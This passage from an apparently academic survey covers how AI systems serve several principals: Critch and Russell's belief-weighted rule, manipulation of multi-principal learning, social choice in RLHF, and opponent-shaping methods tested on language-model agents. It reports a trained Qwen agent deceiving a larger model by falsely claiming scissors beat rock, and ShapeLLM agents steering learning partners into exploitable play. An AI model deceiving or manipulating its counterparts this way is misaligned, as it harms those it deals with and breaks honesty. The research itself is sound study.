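A robot with fixed weights can't follow it. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the robot sees the cake, it gives all of it to Alice if r is above 2/3, all of it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and half to each if r is between 1/3 and 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so it could choose based on the colour, but Bob would still never get more than 20.

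The correct rule follows from writing out the expected utilities. Before the robot starts, principal j's expected utility is a sum over everything the robot might observe, with each observation o contributing Pⱼ(o)·Eⱼ[Uⱼ | o]. What the robot does after seeing o affects only the terms for o. After seeing o, it should therefore maximise

w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[U₂ | o]

The rule multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the robot then observed. The robot also uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that principal. In a longer task, o is the full history of observations, and Pⱼ(o) is its probability given the actions the robot took. If the principals have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

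If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

| After a red cake | Alice | Bob | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 3 |

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the weights measure each person's influence. Alice gets more cake because she won the bet, not because the robot has learned that she deserves it.

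A weaker disagreement may not lead to a bet. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, Alice's weight after a red cake would be 0.6, and the robot would still split it. But small disagreements add up if the robot divides a cake every day and the two hold these 60% beliefs about each one. Every red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and every green cake divides it by 1.5. Once there have been two more red cakes than green ones, Alice's weight is 0.69 and she gets the whole cake. If she is right that each cake has a 60% chance of being red, red cakes will on average get further ahead, and Bob will eventually get almost nothing.

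### Objections to the bet

The betting policy always produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake always produces 40. As with the side bet on steel prices, both principals agree only because each expects to win. If Alice is right about the colour, Bob's true expected utility is 3. If the two colours are equally likely, each can expect only 15. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, because people support the same choice for reasons that can't all be correct.

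It is reasonable to let two companies with their own analysts make such a bet. But in a system that serves the public, people who predict badly because they had less access to information would lose influence over decisions unrelated to their mistake. A designer could limit how far the weights move. With a cap just below 2/3, the robot would always split the cake. Alice and Bob would then each expect 20 instead of 27, but neither could end up with nothing. This seems the better choice for a public system.

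Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same prior cannot disagree under these conditions, so Alice and Bob must have started from different ones. In practice, Bob may have seen something that Alice hasn't, such as the baker's order book. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that Alice would then treat Bob's opinion as evidence and might give up some of her weight in return for his information, a trade that Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't cover.

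Critch also warns that principals may misstate their beliefs, and the cake example shows how much they could gain. Suppose Alice reports her beliefs honestly, but Bob claims to think that red and green are equally likely. After a red cake, the weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, so Alice's is 0.64 and the robot splits the cake. After a green cake, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.5 and Bob gets everything. By his real beliefs, he now expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. The next table gives each principal's expected utility by their real beliefs, with Alice's first:

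| | Bob honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if both claim 50% they are back to splitting the cake.

The loser of the bet may also refuse to honor it. Once Bob sees a red cake, he would want to renegotiate, and real principals usually keep some control over a system they own. Critch and Russell leave this case to future work.

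### Learning what several people want

So far, the agent has known the utility functions. In an assistance game, which models a robot helping one person, only the person knows the reward function, but both try to maximise it, so the person has good reason to teach the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the model to several people. The robot now tries to maximise a welfare function, usually the sum of everyone's rewards, but each person still cares only about their own reward and so has a reason to mislead the robot.

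A heating system that learns from its users can give them a reason to exaggerate. Two housemates each choose the temperature during a trial week, and the system then keeps to the average. One wants 22 degrees and the other chooses 18. If the first honestly chooses 22, the average is 20, but choosing 26 raises it to 22. With N people, one person can bring the average to their own target by choosing N times that target minus the sum of the others' choices.

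A common method of inverse reinforcement learning can be manipulated in nearly the same way. It looks for a reward function whose best behaviour has, on average, the same features as the pooled demonstrations. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues tested it in a simulated 5-by-6 grid, with routes of 40 steps and three features. One person valued the first two features at 0.9 and 1. Honesty was this person's best strategy when the other person valued only the first feature, but when the other valued only the third, the first person did better by demonstrating a route they would never have chosen for themselves. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper with the same main title, shows that a computer can find such routes quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent people from lying.

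A better learning method would not remove the problem, because a theorem by Allan Gibbard applies to any robot that learns from several people, if their demonstrations are treated as votes and the robot's behaviour as the outcome. Suppose a procedure can lead to at least three outcomes, and people may have any preferences over them. Gibbard proved in 1973 that if the procedure involves no chance, and everyone always has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then one person decides alone. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that use chance. If everyone always has such a strategy, the procedure must be a lottery over simpler procedures, each of which either has only two possible outcomes or lets a single person choose from a fixed menu.

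The theorem doesn't apply under some restrictions on preferences. If each person has one ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it, the heating system could use the median instead of the average. With targets of 18, 21 and 22, the third housemate can't raise the median of 21 by claiming to want 26. Most tasks can't be reduced to one scale like this.

### Making people live with their demonstrations

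The housemate who sets the heating to 26 has to spend a week in an overheated room. Both 2020 papers base their remedy on this downside of lying. The earlier one studies a "bandit apprentice" game, in which people first take turns operating a robot. In each turn, a person picks one of several options, such as a dish for the robot to cook, and receives their own reward. The robot sees the choice but not the reward. After each person has had T turns, the robot makes one choice for everyone. Under plurality voting, each person's most frequent choice counts as their vote, and the robot breaks ties at random.

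Suppose one person gets 0.5 from soup, 0.45 from curry and 0.05 from fish. Of the two others, one always picks curry and the other always picks fish. If the first person honestly picks soup, the three dishes tie and the robot's choice is worth 1/3 to them on average. If they vote for curry, it wins and they get 0.45, a gain of about 0.117. But they lose 0.05 each turn they pick curry instead of soup. With three turns, they have to pick curry twice and lose 0.10, so lying leaves them better off, but with five turns they have to pick it three times and lose 0.15, so honesty is better.

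The general condition is T > 2C/ε, where C is the most an option can be worth to anyone and ε is the smallest gap between a person's best and second-best options. To change their vote, a person has to give up their favourite in at least half of their turns. They lose at least εT/2 by doing so, and can't gain more than C from the robot's single choice. In the example, the condition requires more than 20 turns, although five are enough against these particular opponents.

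The later paper gives the person's own work a weight β compared with what the robot does afterwards, so that person i maximises

β·Rᵢ(own demonstration) + E[Rᵢ(robot's behaviour)]

Let M be the largest possible reward, and γ the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one. Honesty is then the best strategy if β > M/γ. For a single choice, this is because a lie loses at least βγ and gains at most M. If a person values soup at 10, curry at 8 and fish at 0, then M is 10 and γ is 2, so β must be above 5. For whole-number rewards, β > M is enough because γ is at least 1. When the robot acts for many steps, a lie can gain much more than M, so the comparison should use the return from the whole task. In a simulated grid, honesty became the better strategy only when β was above about 100, and the social welfare the robot achieved then rose considerably.

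This condition severely limits the remedy, because people usually want a robot so they can do less work themselves. A person who cooks five meals for every one the robot cooks gets little help. A robot that learns from a short demonstration and then works for years is in almost the opposite situation.

Even a smaller penalty for lying helps. For three voters and three options whose values add up to 1 for each voter, lying can benefit a voter under 1/3 of all possible preferences when it carries no penalty. When a voter's own turn counts as much as the robot's choice (β = 1), the share falls to 1/9. (The earlier paper gives the difference as 1/9, but it is 2/9.) Fickinger and colleagues also discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if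 Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

Even honest demonstrations may not contain enough information. Suppose one person values three dishes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle dish has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person ever picks it. If both valued it at only 0.1, and their favourites at 0.9, they would make the same choices. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't made it before. People who prefer earlier rewards then choose dishes in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking. The robot still doesn't learn how strongly they prefer one dish to another. With M options, the guaranteed welfare can fall short of the best possible by a factor proportional to √(M log M).

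### One language model, many judges

Developers of language models face the same problem with many more people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators pick the better of two answers to a question. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training makes the language model produce answers that score well. The usual Bradley–Terry formula is the softmax response for two options, with η = 1 and a single reward function r for everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this does when annotators' preferences differ. With unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each answer, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score, which is how often people prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, so a higher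 win rate always means a higher reward.

For example, 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If developers compare each pair equally often, the results are as follows:

| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Majority contests won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 | 1.24 |
| B | 70% | 1 | 1.55 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to both alternatives. This may be a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks B last. But many developers first replace the individual judgments on each pair with the majority's choice, which looks like routine data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A then comes first, so this step determines which group gets its favourite.

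Further training increases the difference. In the idealised formula, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(k·r), where k measures how strongly the developer optimises. If the three answers start out equally likely, B gets 51% and A gets 38% when k = 1, and B gets about 95% when k = 10.

The ranking also depends on which answers are in the sample. If the sample also contains three paraphrases of A, and annotators are indifferent between the versions, A's average falls to 54% and B's to 52%, so A wins. One remedy, which Halpern and colleagues attribute to Procaccia and co-authors, gives less weight to answers that have many near neighbours. The developer then has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

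A real reward model can't set each answer's reward separately, because it must also score answers it has never seen. If it scores answers by adding up weighted features, it can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen because the same weights must fit all the comparisons at once, and the fit may get a unanimous pair wrong in order to match more influential pairs.

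Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose answers people prefer to those of any other policy at least half of the time, without relying on a single reward function. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the result is a mixture of the three answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and annotators follow the softmax formula with a large η, the best possible average utility is at most about η/2 times what this method achieves. No method that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a smaller factor. The Borda method's worst-case factor is at least about η.

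These are worst cases, and in the example above the Borda method may well be better. Nash learning would always answer A, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. But suppose the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is then 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. A method that uses only data on which answers people prefer can't detect this difference. It also can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is divided into two equal camps with strong views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the different groups under fairly mild conditions. Developers should therefore record which judgments came from the same person.

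They could then keep the disagreement instead of averaging it. Halpern and some of his co-authors proposed in 2025 to fit a small set of reward functions that together reproduce how often people prefer each answer. In the example, two functions with weights of 60% and 40% would do this exactly. A chatbot could show the answer each function scores highest, or pick between those answers at random. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that training on averages serves an average user who may not exist. Personalisation works when each person can have a separate answer, though it may reinforce what that person already believes. It doesn't help when everyone has to share the same decision, as with the heating system.

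### Annotators with a reason to exaggerate

Annotators who know how a developer will use their judgments can manipulate the result, a weakness that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also attributes to current training methods. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be read as a choice between two styles of answer. The first style has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 units of humour, and the second has 0.75 units of detail and no humour. One annotator values only detail and the other only humour. If both are honest, the developer chooses the first style because its total utility is higher, 1 against 0.75, and the annotator who likes detail gets 0.5. If that annotator pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, so the developer chooses the second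 style and the annotator gets 0.75. In a similar example, the same lie also works against a method that maximises the smaller of the two utilities.

Preventing all such lies limits the welfare a method can guarantee. Using Gibbard's theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if honesty is always the best strategy for each of k annotators, the method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. For instance, a method that obeys one of ten annotators gives no one a reason to lie, but it may choose an answer that only this person likes when another would have pleased all ten almost as much.

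They propose estimating each annotator's feature weights separately, taking the median for each feature, and choosing the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of these medians. The policy must be able to adjust every feature independently, which rules out the choice between two fixed styles above. When this holds, the amount an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator.

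Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the policy approaches the best possible welfare as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This result requires the median preference to approach the average one, which may not happen when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of annotators give humour a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34, but the median stays at −0.1 however many people the developer asks. The method would remove the humour, although adding it would raise total welfare.

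## Training separate agents that each pursue their own objective

Principals who don't want to share one system can each train their own agent and let the agents interact. In independent learning, each agent maximises its own return and treats the others as part of its environment. The developers can instead reward every agent with the sum of all the agents' rewards. In opponent shaping, each agent maximises its own return, but its training accounts for how its actions change what the others learn.

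### Independent learning and the sum of rewards

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always pays more, so two independent learners both learn to defect.

Repeated play makes cooperation possible because a partner can react to earlier moves. Suppose both agents cooperate half of the time overall, but the partner's probability of cooperating is higher by d after the learner has cooperated than after it has defected. Each unit of extra cooperation then changes the learner's average payoff by 3.5d − 1.5, so cooperating more raises that payoff only if d is above about 0.43. Agents with random policies start with d near zero, so they usually learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. Piche and colleagues trace this finding for small neural networks back to work by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites in 1996.

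If both agents receive the sum of the rewards, each gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect, so each does better by cooperating whatever the other does. But using the sum removes each agent's incentive to favor its own principal. In the bracket trade, the two rewards add up to (100 − p) + (p − 60) = 40 at any price p, so the manufacturer's agent has no reason to prefer a price of 65 to one of 95. A supplier that trained its agent only on its own reward could take nearly the whole surplus. The sum is also the utilitarian welfare function, so it depends on the scale each developer chose for the rewards.

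### LOLA

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent shaping in 2018 with an algorithm called LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, meaning the numbers that training adjusts. An independent learner changes θ₁ to increase J₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead increases

J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α·∇₂J₂(θ₁, θ₂))

where α is the partner's learning rate and ∇₂J₂ is the direction in which the partner will change its parameters to raise its own return. That direction depends on θ₁, so the agent can gain by changing what the partner learns.

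Suppose the partner currently cooperates in half of the rounds, whatever the agent does. The agent could cooperate at random half of the time, or it could cooperate with probability 0.75 after the partner cooperates and 0.25 after the partner defects. Both policies earn the agent 2.25 a round, so an independent learner has no reason to prefer either. But the partner's gradient is −1.5 against the random policy and +0.25 against the responsive one. With α = 0.1, one update lowers the partner's cooperation rate to 0.35 against the random policy, and the agent then earns about 1.73 a round. Against the responsive policy, the rate rises to 0.525 and the agent earns about 2.32. LOLA accounts for this update, so it favours the responsive policy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

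Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, point out that LOLA needs to know the partner's learning rule, uses noisy higher-order derivatives and considers only the immediate effect on the partner's update. According to Piche and colleagues, its computing cost also grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹. (LOLA agents from separate training runs can also fail to cooperate with each other.)

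### Advantage Alignment

In 2025, Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues published Advantage Alignment, a method that needs less computation. It assumes that the partner chooses actions by a softmax over their expected returns. An agent can therefore get the partner to repeat a helpful action by raising the partner's return from it, without calculating the partner's next update.

An agent's advantage at step t, written Aₜ, is the return that follows the joint action minus the return the agent could normally expect from that state. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For agent 1, Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ₜ in that update with

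Cₜ = A¹ₜ + β · γ · A²ₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The first term is the agent's own present advantage, and with β = 0 nothing else remains, which gives independent learning. The sum measures how well things have recently gone for the agent, with older steps counting for less because of the discount factor γ. The partner's present advantage, A²ₜ, measures how much the current joint action helps or harms the partner. In the derivation, β is how strongly the partner responds to differences in return (the η of the earlier softmax formula). In practice, the developer sets it by trial.

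Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9. One step ago, the agent had an advantage of +2. Its present action has an advantage of −1 for itself and +3 for its partner. The sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the added term is 1 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 4.86, and the total is +3.86. Ordinary training would make this action less likely, but Advantage Alignment makes it more likely. If the past advantage was −2, the added term becomes −4.86 and the total −5.86. The table adds two cases in which the action harms the partner:

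| Own past advantage | Own present advantage | Partner's present advantage | Total | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | +3 | +3.86 | Encourages a costly favour after a good outcome |
| −2 | −1 | +3 | −5.86 | Discourages the same favour after a bad outcome |
| −2 | −1 | −3 | +3.86 | Encourages costly retaliation after a bad outcome |
| +2 | +1 | −3 | −3.86 | Discourages exploitation after a good outcome |

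The agent thus learns to reciprocate, although the formula doesn't account for whether the partner caused the good or bad outcome. The product of a negative past advantage and a negative advantage for the partner is also positive. Piche and colleagues found that with a large β, agents could exploit this by producing negative advantages for themselves to increase the added term. They therefore used the smallest β that reliably moved training away from selfish play.

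The right β also depends on the scale of the partner's rewards. If the partner's developer triples those rewards, A²ₜ becomes 9 and the total in the first row rises from 3.86 to 13.58. To keep the update the same, the agent's developer would have to divide β by three.

### Language models in three social dilemmas

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models in a 2025 paper, revised in 2026. Because language models learn from human writing, they might have cooperative tendencies that small networks lack. To test whether those tendencies survive training, Piche and colleagues first trained several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by independent learning.

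The experiments used three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and both know how much each item is worth to each player.

In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both propose at the same time how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their proposals. They see each other's hands and proposals before the next round, so a lie can affect later rounds.

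The best joint plan in Trust-and-Split is for both players to tell the truth about their hands and give every coin to the player with the winning hand. This earns the pair 100 a round, or an average of 50 each. If both always ask for ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 in half the rounds and 5 in the others, an average of 27.5.

All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they were more cooperative before training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all ten coins anyway. The honest messages didn't help because neither player used them to benefit the other.

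For Advantage Alignment, Piche and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight training runs per game. To estimate an advantage, they played a group of games with the same random events and compared each return with the average return of the other games in the group. In half of the games, the agent played against a stored earlier version of itself. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split:

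| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Independent learning | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards | Independent learning | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Independent learning | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

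Agents trained to maximize the sum of returns scored highest when paired with each other, but lowest when paired with a selfish agent. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned a lower joint payoff but lost little to selfish agents. They took more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators, as expected, since they still pursue their own return.

The agents averaged 41.6 across eight runs, but in two of those runs they still became greedy. If those two runs scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. A developer who trains only once therefore takes a considerable risk of getting a greedy agent.

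In Split No-Comm, pairs of Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for pairs of greedy players, which always asked for everything. When an Advantage Alignment agent played a greedy player, the agent earned 82.0 and the greedy player earned 86.5. An unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 against the greedy player, which earned 141.7.

Over three runs of the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents earned 2.96 a round, nearly the full 3 for mutual cooperation. With β = 0, they earned 1. Without the method's stored earlier versions of the agents, play in Split No-Comm fell to the greedy level, and without its group comparison, the agents didn't learn to cooperate in Trust-and-Split.

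Piche and colleagues also trained a selfish Qwen agent against a much larger fixed model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 2025, at its low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit the larger model in Trust-and-Split. For example, when it held scissors and its partner held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should have the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. A selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent found no such weakness and learned to cooperate, because cooperation was its best response.

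This is good evidence against one kind of exploitation, but the learners that failed to exploit the agent came from the same base model. The method also didn't transfer directly to Olmo 3 7B. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed output.

Developers also have to supply the partner's advantages during training, although the trained agent acts only on its own observations. Supplying them was easy in the experiments because the same people trained both sides. But the manufacturer and the supplier would have to share their rewards, or each would have to simulate the other with an estimate of its reward function. A wrong estimate could teach an agent to reward or punish the wrong actions.

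### Shaping to exploit

The same principle can also make a partner easier to exploit. Garcia Segura and colleagues built ShapeLLM, in which one language model, the shaper, plays several episodes against another that is still learning. Both models were Gemma 2 2B, and each episode had 20 rounds. The partner updated its parameters after each episode, while the shaper trained only after five episodes, on its total reward across all of them. The shaper could therefore give up some early reward if that changed the partner's later behavior.

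The shaper's prompt contained the last pair of actions and a running count of each pair. This let the shaper detect changes in its partner without seeing the partner's parameters. LOLA looks ahead by one update, whereas ShapeLLM can learn from the combined effect of several updates.

Garcia Segura and colleagues report that when both models learned independently, they settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and earned 1 a round, but a shaper could steer its partner into exploitable behavior. Shapers did the same in chicken (where the worst outcome comes when neither player gives way) and in the zero-sum game of matching pennies. In a stag hunt and a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping improved the result for both models.

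The shaper maximised its own reward in all these games, so whether shaping helps the partner depends on the game and on how the partner learns. In these games, the partner saw only the rules and the last pair of actions, and treated the shaper as a fixed part of its environment. An agent with more memory, or one that also used shaping, might be harder to exploit. Still, a principal whose agent keeps learning from its trading partners should check whether they are teaching it to accept worse terms.

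The training methods differ greatly in what they require the developer to know about the partner:

| Method | Information about the partner during training |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | None about its rewards |
| Sum of rewards | Its reward at every step |
| LOLA | Its reward function, policy and learning rule, or estimates of them |
| Advantage Alignment | Its advantages, which the developer calculates from its rewards |
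| ShapeLLM | Its actions while it learns, plus the payoff table in the prompt |

### Steering towards a better equilibrium

In some games, the agents agree on which equilibrium is best, but independent learning usually leads them to another. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a hunter who chooses hare always gets 3, while one who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. Both hunters choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. But stag is the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it with probability above 3/4, so agents that start out unsure of each other tend to learn to hunt hare.

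Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, study how to enlarge an equilibrium's basin of attraction, meaning the set of starting policies from which learning reaches it. Their update is

ordinary gradient + λ · (own-learning correction + peer-learning correction)

where λ sets the strength of the corrections. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's present policy affects its own later updates. The peer-learning correction accounts for its effect on the other agents' updates, as in LOLA, but over several steps. They take both corrections from an existing algorithm, Meta-MAPG.

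They tested 441 pairs of starting policies in a stag hunt. Ordinary learning led to mutual stag hunting from 27.0% of them, and the corrected update from 42.6%. To find out which correction mattered, they ran each version 100 times in two games:

| Update | Stag hunt, success | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction | 27% | 8% |
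| With peer-learning correction | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

The gain came from the peer-learning correction. The difference between 32% and 37% could easily be due to chance. Most runs still failed in both games, although a much stronger correction (λ = 5) raised the stag hunt success rate to 62.8%.

The correction usually doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so it shifts the point where learning stops. For example, if the ordinary gradient near an equilibrium at x = 1 is 1 − x and the correction adds 0.1, learning stops at x = 1.1. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore reduce λ to zero once the agents seem to have entered the right basin. They prove that ordinary learning then converges to the equilibrium if the agents are in that basin and stay there. In the stag hunt, this schedule succeeded in 42.5% of runs, compared with 41.25% for a constant correction, so reducing λ had no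 clear benefit.

The results with neural networks were weak. In Overcooked, a simulated kitchen, the peer-learning correction had the highest average return over 25 runs, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for the ordinary method. But a single run that scored 117 contributed 4.68 of that 4.77, and the median run scored zero. Switching the corrections off at a fixed time failed in all 25 runs.

Lee and colleagues' method, Phi-Actor-Critic, trains agents with an objective that maximizes their total expected return while limiting each agent's regret, which is how much it could have gained by choosing a different action while the others kept theirs. If no agent has any regret, the joint behavior is a correlated equilibrium. For each agent, the algorithm keeps a penalty weight that rises while regret is above 0.15 and falls while it is below. A central network estimates returns and regrets for all the agents,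 so the developer needs every agent's rewards during training.

The method reached mutual stag hunting in the stag hunt and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The second result is harder to interpret because, with the payoffs Lee and colleagues used, an agent gains 2 in a round by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation isn't a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. The agents played 25 rounds at a time, and cooperation could be more stable if they punished defection in later rounds. But the reported paths of the policies show only where the agents ended up, and don't establish that they would punish defection.

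In Harvest, a simulation in which apples regrow faster when more apples are left nearby, agents trained with Phi-Actor-Critic collected a total reward of 134.3. Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard method that also uses a central network during training, collected 116.6 but divided it more equally. On an index combining reward and equality, Phi-Actor-Critic scored 99.4 and MAPPO scored 95.5, and these scores overlapped given the variation over five runs.

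In a game of tag, MAPPO earned 228 and Phi-Actor-Critic earned 13. The gap between agents' regrets was about 2,190 for MAPPO and 54 for Phi-Actor-Critic. Lee and colleagues treat the smaller gap as a success, but a principal who cares about the agents' returns may reasonably disagree.

### Equilibrium play with unknown payoffs

All these methods change the agents through training. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect every developer to use the same special training, and studies agents that work out their partner's strategy during play. Kang proves that under certain assumptions such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game, even if they don't know their own payoffs at the start.

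In each round, an agent follows these steps:

1. It updates a probability for every strategy on a list of those its partner might be using, based on the partner's past actions.
2. It updates a probability for every payoff table on a list of those it might have, based on the noisy rewards it has received.
3. It draws one strategy and one payoff table at random according to these probabilities.
4. It chooses the best plan for the future against that strategy and with those payoffs.

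The agent never learns its partner's payoffs because it only needs to predict what the partner will do. While the agent is still uncertain, acting on a random draw from its beliefs can reduce its payoff. If it knows its own payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, and assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible partner strategies, its expected loss is at most 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. This bound approaches zero as the agent becomes certain of one strategy.

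The proof requires each agent's lists to be finite and to contain its partner's true strategy and its own true payoff table. Play must eventually rule out every alternative that would change the agent's decisions. The agents must also see all past actions, know how the noise in their rewards behaves and carry out the plans they choose. The theorem does not cover a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors.

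It is hard to ensure that the list includes the partner's true strategy, because the partner is learning too. Kang replies that a partner's rule for learning and acting is a fixed strategy, since it determines what the partner does after every possible history. This is correct, but the list must then include that entire rule, which a developer will rarely know for an agent that another company built.

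Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B playing against a copy of itself in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a version of Bach or Stravinsky. Each game had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds, scored on rounds 190 to 200. One version of the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. Another predicted the partner's next action and then responded. The third used the sampling method above.

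When payoffs were unknown, the sampling method produced actions consistent with some equilibrium at least 90% of the time in every game. The simpler versions also reached 100% in several games. But this score counts mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma as a success, so it is a poor measure of how well the agents did.

A stricter score counted only a particular cooperative path. With unknown payoffs, the sampling method followed that path 73% to 79% of the time, while neither of the other versions exceeded 15% in any game. With known payoffs, the sampling method scored at least 99.5% and the others scored zero. These large differences suggest that planning several rounds ahead helps a model keep to a cooperative strategy.

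However, each agent was given that strategy in its prompt and told to expect that its partner might well follow it. The agents' lists of possible payoffs were also unusually helpful, because each entry could take nine values, evenly spaced around the true one. The experiment tested whether agents could carry out a suggested plan while learning their payoffs, which is much easier than agreeing on a plan with a stranger.

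### Choosing among good outcomes

Opponent shaping gives an agent a reason to reward cooperation and resist exploitation. This is enough when the agents agree on what they should do instead of defecting, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Bach or Stravinsky, going to either concert together is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and the Advantage Alignment formula doesn't favour a fair coin toss between the two over always going to Bach. Which outcome the agents learn may depend on their starting policies or on who learns faster.

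Adding a welfare function to the training objective selects an outcome, but the developer makes that choice. In the uneven concert game, both concerts satisfy Lee and colleagues' regret limits, and maximising total return selects Bach, as the utilitarian rule does. Shcherbinin and colleagues take the target equilibrium as given and say their method doesn't address the normative problem of choosing between criteria such as welfare and fairness.

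Two companies could therefore both use shaping and still fail to reach a deal. If one trains its agent to treat Bach as the cooperative choice and the other does the same for Stravinsky, each agent may treat the other's choice as a defection and punish it to try to change the other's behavior. Both then earn zero for as long as the punishment lasts.

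## Making cooperation hold with punishment, payments and contracts

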